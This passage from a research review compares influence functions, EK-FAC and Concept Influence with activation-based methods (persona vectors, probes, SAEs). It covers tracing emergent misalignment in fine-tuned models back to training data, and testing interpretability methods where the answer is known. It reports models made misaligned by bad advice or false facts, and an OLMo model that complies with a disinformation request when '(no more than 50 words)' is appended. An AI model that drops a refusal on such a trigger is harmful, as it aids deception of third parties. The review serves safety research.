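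Concept Influence uses gradients, yet its scores correlate with those of the activation methods. This complicates Kowal and colleagues' conclusion that gradient methods and activation methods measure fundamentally different kinds of influence. Much of the disagreement between methods seems to come from what they target. Three of them measure something about the trait, but the influence function measures what makes a particular harmful answer more likely, including the answer's vocabulary and layout. This is one reason its top examples often share words with the query.

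Paulo and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind Concept Influence, made the target more specific without a persona vector. They sampled ten answers to each test question, had a judge score them, and weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, and whatever they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out. Concept Influence may owe some of its advantage to a similar effect, since a persona vector is also a contrast between two sets of answers. Comparing the two methods on the same data would show how much the vector itself adds.

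### Cost and ordinary training data

The activation methods are much faster. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

| Method | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |

The times for the gradient methods don't include approximating the inverse Hessian, so the full difference is larger. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt.

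The activation methods can also screen data before anyone trains on it. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out that influence methods trace a known behaviour back to the data, and before fine-tuning there is no behaviour to trace.

The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best on a more realistic dataset, OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of its content is toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English conversations, which raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. Training on the safest 5% according to the vector filter gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did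 slightly worse than the influence function on very small subsets, though within the margin of error, and better once the subset exceeded 10% of the data.

This result is useful for choosing training data, but it is weak evidence about influence. The evil scores are all near the bottom of a 100-point scale. Any small subset contains fewer toxic conversations than the full dataset, so the fairest comparison is with a random 5% of the data. Openly toxic text is also the easiest kind for a persona vector to detect. Wrong sums are a harder test, and the vector filter failed on them.

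### The "2,000 times" comparison

Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by the SAE features active on them and added up the influence of each group. Their query was an answer from the fine-tuned Qwen that recommended a black-market weapon for revenge and mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Concept Influence's top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the influence function's.

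That ratio shows very little, because the two scores are in different units. One is a change in the loss on an answer, and the other is a change in an activation along a vector. Doubling the length of the persona vector would double every Concept Influence score without changing the ranking.

The difference in themes also comes partly from the method itself, since a method that uses an evil vector should favour topics that resemble evil. A better test is to remove whole groups of examples in order of influence and retrain the model. Kowal and colleagues did this for Qwen on the opinions data, and Concept Influence again worked better, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the examples.

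### Other head-to-head tests

Paulo and colleagues tested whether influence scores add anything to a judgement of how harmful each example is. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of career advice, all of it bad. They then filtered the dataset in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each filter, using different random seeds and data orders. After training on the full dataset, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the 20% with the most influence reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%.

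The researchers used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies, as a baseline. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. In another test, the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard had a 99.98% chance of ranking a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well, so a method can be worse at recognising bad advice and still be good at finding the examples that contribute to misalignment.

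The training examples that matter also differ between models. For bad car advice, the example rankings from most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. A classifier such as WildGuard can't account for these differences because it gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it.

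Rosser and Lee got a much poorer result from EK-FAC in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed the half of the data that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
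| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The activation-shift method compares how fine-tuning changed the activations on each example with how it changed them on questions that reveal the behaviour. It removed fewer of the risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment as EK-FAC did. So the EK-FAC ranking seems to have missed some of the examples with the most effect, which an influence method should find. The two studies built their queries differently and removed different amounts of data, and some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs. The language-model judge, which only read the text, did best.

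Nearly every method failed on more ordinary traits. Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of a general fine-tuning dataset that a method ranked highest was usually no better than removing random examples. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Most of the habits also appeared when the researchers trained only on coding problems, so they suspect that the model had already learned these habits and that fine-tuning just brought them out. If so, there may be no small set of examples responsible for them.

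Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. OLMo 2 7B refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. But after training on preference data, which pairs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, it complied 95% of the time if the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The researchers computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between complying and refusing over 150 such prompts. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers matched this vector.

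Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation method ranked highest and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than a language-model judge or a gradient method called LESS achieved. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. The activation ranking took about 12 GPU-hours once the vector was ready, compared with 128 for LESS. LESS and the judge reduced the behaviour more when the fewest pairs were removed, so the activation method was not the best at picking out the most harmful pairs. LESS doesn't use a Hessian, so this experiment doesn't compare activations with the kind of influence function that Kowal and colleagues used.

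The method resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. It may suit preference data particularly well, because preference training explicitly pushes the model away from the rejected answer and towards the preferred one. This makes the difference in activations between the two answers a more natural substitute for the gradient.

### What a direction leaves out

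Concept Influence uses gradients, but because it relies on a persona vector, it can only trace a trait that someone has chosen and that shows up in the activations. As with the snake probe, the tracing can't independently test the vector. The retraining tests provide some check, because the judge evaluates the model's answers without using the vector.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that persona vectors track harmful training. Data that shifted the activations further along the evil vector led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. But different datasets may cause misalignment in different ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. For versions of one OLMo model, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice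 had an average cosine of 0.77, while the average for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

They also found that misalignment after training was weaker on prompts whose activations in the original model were further from those on the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. These directions come from fine-tuned models, whereas persona vectors come from instructions, so the study doesn't directly test Concept Influence. But it suggests that a single direction probably won't work equally well for every kind of harmful data.

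A high activation along a direction also does not show that a text will teach the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated SAE features linked to misalignment. They then fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features. This did raise the activation of the chosen feature in 21 cases, as expected from the ranking.

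Training on the documents produced little misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers tidied them and turned them into prompts and answers. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model that reached this rate gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. When a language model wrote new prompts and answers based on the same documents, the rate rose to as much as 10.4%, with far less incoherence. New text based on random documents had a smaller effect, so both the content and the way it was written mattered. An influence score with the SAE feature as its observable could therefore correctly predict the rise in activation but still do poorly at identifying which documents cause harm.

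Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar gap when they taught Qwen3.6-27B false facts. For each of 12 facts, they generated two sets of answers asserting the same falsehood. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which it was true. They then fine-tuned Qwen on only the questions and answers, without these instructions. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet both sets had similar projections onto all eight persona vectors they tried, including the one for evil, so the projections could be used to identify the data as false but not to predict how much misalignment it would cause.

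A different activation measurement did track the harm, but only after fine-tuning. The researchers used a truthfulness probe to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still favoured the true fact over the false one it had learned to state. Among the models trained on the first set of answers, this preference correlated at 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers.

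## Testing both methods where the right answer is known

Two methods can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. To tell which, researchers need cases where they already know what a method should find. For influence, they can create such cases by controlling the training data. For activations, they mostly use cases where there is nothing to find, such as random labels or an untrained network.

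### Taking a construction out of the corpus

*Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, split a corpus into sentences that have some property and sentences that don't. The researchers trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. If only the first model learned the property, it probably learned it from the sentences left out of the second model's training data, so an influence method should rank those sentences highest.

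The models used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of freely licensed text. The properties were four grammatical constructions that depend on small sets of words or rare types of sentence. Each construction was tested with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for models trained on the largest corpus.

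| Construction | Example pair | Full model | Filtered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

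Three of the filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better. The fourth still handled quantifiers after "there" well, perhaps because the filter caught only 78% of such sentences in a hand-checked sample. The wh-island test is the weakest of the four, because its filter had a precision and a recall of only 62% and even the full model did little better than chance on its pairs.

The researchers then took the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they measured how much each of 5 million sampled training sentences influenced the grammatical sentence, and subtracted its influence on the ungrammatical one. The subtraction removes most of what the two sentences have in common, such as "the boy hurt". The next table shows what share of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the construction. All three methods scale the gradients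 to the same length. The simplest compares them directly, while TrackStar and K-FAC also correct for curvature.

| Construction | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

A random ranking would score the construction's share of the corpus, and the researchers deliberately chose rare constructions. For example, in a Wikipedia corpus from another study, about 1.2% of sentences matched a similar filter for quantifiers after "there". K-FAC scored highest on all four constructions, far above a random ranking.

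BM25, the keyword search, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. It scored about the same as K-FAC on wh-islands and lower than K-FAC on the other two. The reflexive test is easy for BM25 because the sentences in a pair differ only in a word like "himself". After the subtraction, BM25 is searching for that word, and every sentence that contains it counts as correct.

K-FAC was generally more precise on pairs that the model had learned from the construction than on the other pairs, though the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands. If influence scores reflected only shared wording, K-FAC would be equally precise on both groups, so the scores do seem to depend partly on what the model has learned.

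When K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun matched the one in the query 96% of the time. This is evidence that the model learned about "himself" from sentences with "himself", but not that it treats reflexives as one concept. The results were somewhat broader for negative polarity items, such as "ever", "anymore" and "at all", where about 17% of the matching sentences contained a different item from the one in the query.

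The subtraction also makes the test easier than ordinary use, where nobody supplies an ungrammatical counterpart. Ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone gave similar results for wh-islands and quantifiers but much worse results for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Two methods can also rank individual sentences very differently and still be about equally good at finding the right kind of sentence. The researchers compared their compressed version of K-FAC with the query batching that Grosse and colleagues used on much larger models. On a small set of queries, the two sets of scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75, but the precision of query batching was always within 6 percentage points of the best version's.

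### Facts are a harder test

The researchers repeated the experiment with facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right answer first among the candidates in all three phrasings. Guessing would pass this test at most about 0.1% of the time. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. To filter out a fact, they removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed every sentence that contained just one of the names, unless that name was very common.

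| Training text | Facts tested | Known by full model | Known by filtered model | Known only by full model | Known only by filtered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freely licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 facts | 30 facts |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 facts | 158 facts |

Filtering made surprisingly little difference, and the last column makes the "right answer" doubtful. The filtered Wikipedia model knew 158 facts that the full model didn't, so some of the 261 facts that only the full model knew could also be due to chance. The two models saw their data in different orders, and the researchers trained each only once. The influence methods were therefore judged against a much less certain answer here than for grammar.

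Their precision was also lower, at no more than 35% on the freely licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. BM25 did worse than the best influence method, because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves it matching "France" rather than sentences about both places. BM25 improved substantially without the subtraction, which fits earlier findings that keyword search is good at finding statements of a fact.

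On Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Others had the form of the fact but not its content, such as a sentence about the capital of another country. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. If they are right, the fragments rank highly because of this scaling, not because the model learned much from them.

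### When an "irrelevant" sentence is a real cause

A sentence without the property isn't necessarily an error. The experiment shows that the model needed the missing sentences, but not that the remaining ones had no effect. Many of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences for reflexives contained no reflexive but had related grammar, as in "the boy hurt his knee". A model has to keep track of the boy's gender both to predict "his" and to choose "himself" over "herself". If it uses the same weights for both, training on sentences like this one can also help it predict reflexives.

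A model's answers can also have indirect causes. The full model got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, but after the researchers filtered out sentences about Warsaw, the model correctly named Prague. They suggest that Warsaw had been competing with Prague as an answer. If so, sentences about Poland were a cause of a mistake about the Czech Republic, although no reader would have picked them out.

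*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, from October 2026, tests such causes by removing them. It uses "direct evidence" to mean sentences that contain a construction, and "indirect evidence" to mean other sentences that help a model learn it. The researchers trained five small transformers, each with 67 million weights, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting weights.

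For 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank every training sentence by its influence on a set of minimal pairs. Their observable was

−log σ(m),

where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns m into a number between 0 and 1. This loss falls as the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grows. It also gives more weight to pairs where the preference is weak or wrong, since those are the ones that a little more training could change.

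They then set aside all the direct evidence their filters could find and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained the model from the same starting weights and tested it on minimal pairs they had not used for the ranking. For comparison, they removed either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 that shared the most vocabulary with the pairs according to BM25. The table shows accuracy after each removal for six of the 15 phenomena.

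| Example pair | Random | BM25 | Influential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| The dress / dresses crumples | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
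| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 sentences usually lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, so the influence scores measured something other than shared vocabulary. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

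This is strong evidence that influence functions can find real causes that a reader would dismiss. However, some of these causes are less indirect than the name implies. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns removed only the nouns in the test pairs. One influential sentence contains "those products", an ordinary example of the construction with a noun that isn't in those pairs. The filters may also have missed some direct evidence, and the researchers did not check a sample by hand.

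Other examples are more clearly indirect. For the pair about the actresses, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." This sentence has a reflexive, but the words between "several" and "themselves" do not form a relative clause like "that thought about Alice". Influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, across the 11 phenomena where this comparison was possible.

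Failure to learn a rule doesn't explain the very low scores in the last rows, because a model that hadn't learned the rule would guess and score about 50%. At 6.3%, the model is choosing the wrong sentence almost every time. The top-ranked training sentences push the model towards one member of each test pair, so removing them leaves data that favours the other. This could happen with any preference, including one that has nothing to do with grammar. The researchers acknowledge that, where a model had not learned a phenomenon well, removal may only have changed its preferences about the wording of the test sentences. The drop confirms that the influence scores work, but it doesn't show that the model had learned a grammatical concept.

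For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, they also compared the influential indirect sentences with 60,000 direct ones. Removing the direct sentences did less harm than removing the indirect ones in every case. However, the comparison favours the indirect sentences, because they were the most influential of their kind while the direct ones were a random sample. Direct evidence still tended to rank highly. For quantifiers after "there", it made up 90% of the top 100 sentences, close to K-FAC's 86% in *Under the Influence*.

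Indirect evidence can also show which phenomena a model treats alike. On average, two phenomena from the same linguistic category shared 11.7% of their influential sentences, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different categories. Grouping the phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that had more than one member: determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement, and the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. The researchers chose the phenomena but did not use the categories to group them.

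### Probes and random labels

A probe doesn't rank training data, so researchers can't test it by removing ranked sentences and retraining the model. The standard check is the control task, which uses random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied it to ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

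| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes looked equally good on the real labels, but the large neural network did almost as well on the random ones. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear probe memorised a lot.

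The choice of probe can also change which layer seems to hold a concept. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random labels.

That explanation points to a weakness in the control task. A probe has to recognise a word to memorise its random label, and how easily it can do this depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that its own method scored 74% on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked the method worst of those compared, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore suggests that a probe may have failed but doesn't prove it.

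Researchers now design control tasks to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

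No control task can show that the model uses what a probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment on tense is closer to a test with a known answer, because they built the task so that tense could not help. Their probes still found tense. This can happen because, as Hewitt and Liang explain, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

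### Planting features for an SAE to find

Nobody knows the correct list of features for real activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity, and counted how many of the original directions each one recovered.

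When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. It keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Almost all the directions that the four types recovered were common ones. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

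When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Another type of sparse autoencoder recovered 3 of the 3,200. The artificial features were independent of one another, which real concepts usually aren't. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make the problem even harder.

If an SAE has no feature for a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, especially if the concept is rare.

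### Features without learning

An untrained network gives the opposite test, since it has no learned concepts to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then tried to recognise other examples from the description. In many cases, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

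Even in a random network, each token starts as its own vector, which is the same at every occurrence. An SAE can therefore find a direction for a token such as "States", and the description "the word States" will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues instead gave tokens a new random vector at each occurrence, the scores fell to nearly chance.

In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. An SAE feature that responds to many different words with the same role is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, even if both have accurate descriptions.

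Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed the SAE's feature directions at random values and trained only the rest of it, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They looked for the feature that best detected each concept, such as the topic of a news story. The best features from the random SAE had an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as those from an ordinary SAE; guessing would score 0.50. Among more than 73,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

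Changing the model's output was a harder test for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues edited features to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. The gap disappeared when the directions could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A vector that meets this condition can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. These SAEs therefore had room to learn something, so their success doesn't show that random directions are enough. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict on SAEs.

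Simple methods that start from labelled examples are another baseline. In Drechsel and Herbold's comparison, a difference in average activations detected a concept better than an SAE feature did. Published results on steering conflict. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can perform better.

### Training the same SAE twice

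If SAEs found the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs one to one to maximize the total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

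By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared features also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words.

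SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs recovered the most planted features in Korznikov and colleagues' test, but that test didn't include the standard type, so the two results don't conflict. Consistent SAEs could still be inaccurate, since two SAEs could reliably make the same mistake.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the differences between runs. Features that change from run to run contribute less to rebuilding the activations and to the model's predictions, and they tend to respond to rare surface forms. As a group, they occupy much the same region of activation space each time, so the SAEs seem to be dividing the same region into features differently.

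The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with that one, and an SAE trained on 50 million shared 29%. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was only slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions. Good reconstruction again doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones.

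SAEs with a different random start might have matched a different set of Gordon and colleagues' clusters.

### Different errors and shared ones

An influence method can credit a training example that only resembles the query, as K-FAC probably did with "Buenos Aires, October 23." A reader can't tell such errors from indirect evidence, because both look irrelevant. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the examples and retraining, provided they do the same with a matched random set. A probe's typical error is to find information that the model contains but never uses. SAE features can have this problem too, and a feature may also describe a word that any network would represent, even an untrained one.

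These errors are not fully independent, because both approaches find individual words easily. Nearly all of K-FAC's correct results for "himself" contained that word. Probes can score well by recognising words, and SAEs can find single-word features in a random network. Gordon and colleagues' clusters matched SAE features most often when recognising one word was enough, as in "United States".

Some of those matches might therefore appear even with an SAE trained on a random network. Pythia's weights from before training are public, so researchers could repeat the comparison with SAEs trained on a model with those weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights lowered the description scores more in small models such as Pythia-70M, which Gordon and colleagues used, than in larger ones, so the match rate might fall considerably. Any remaining matches would show only that both methods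 can detect a word.
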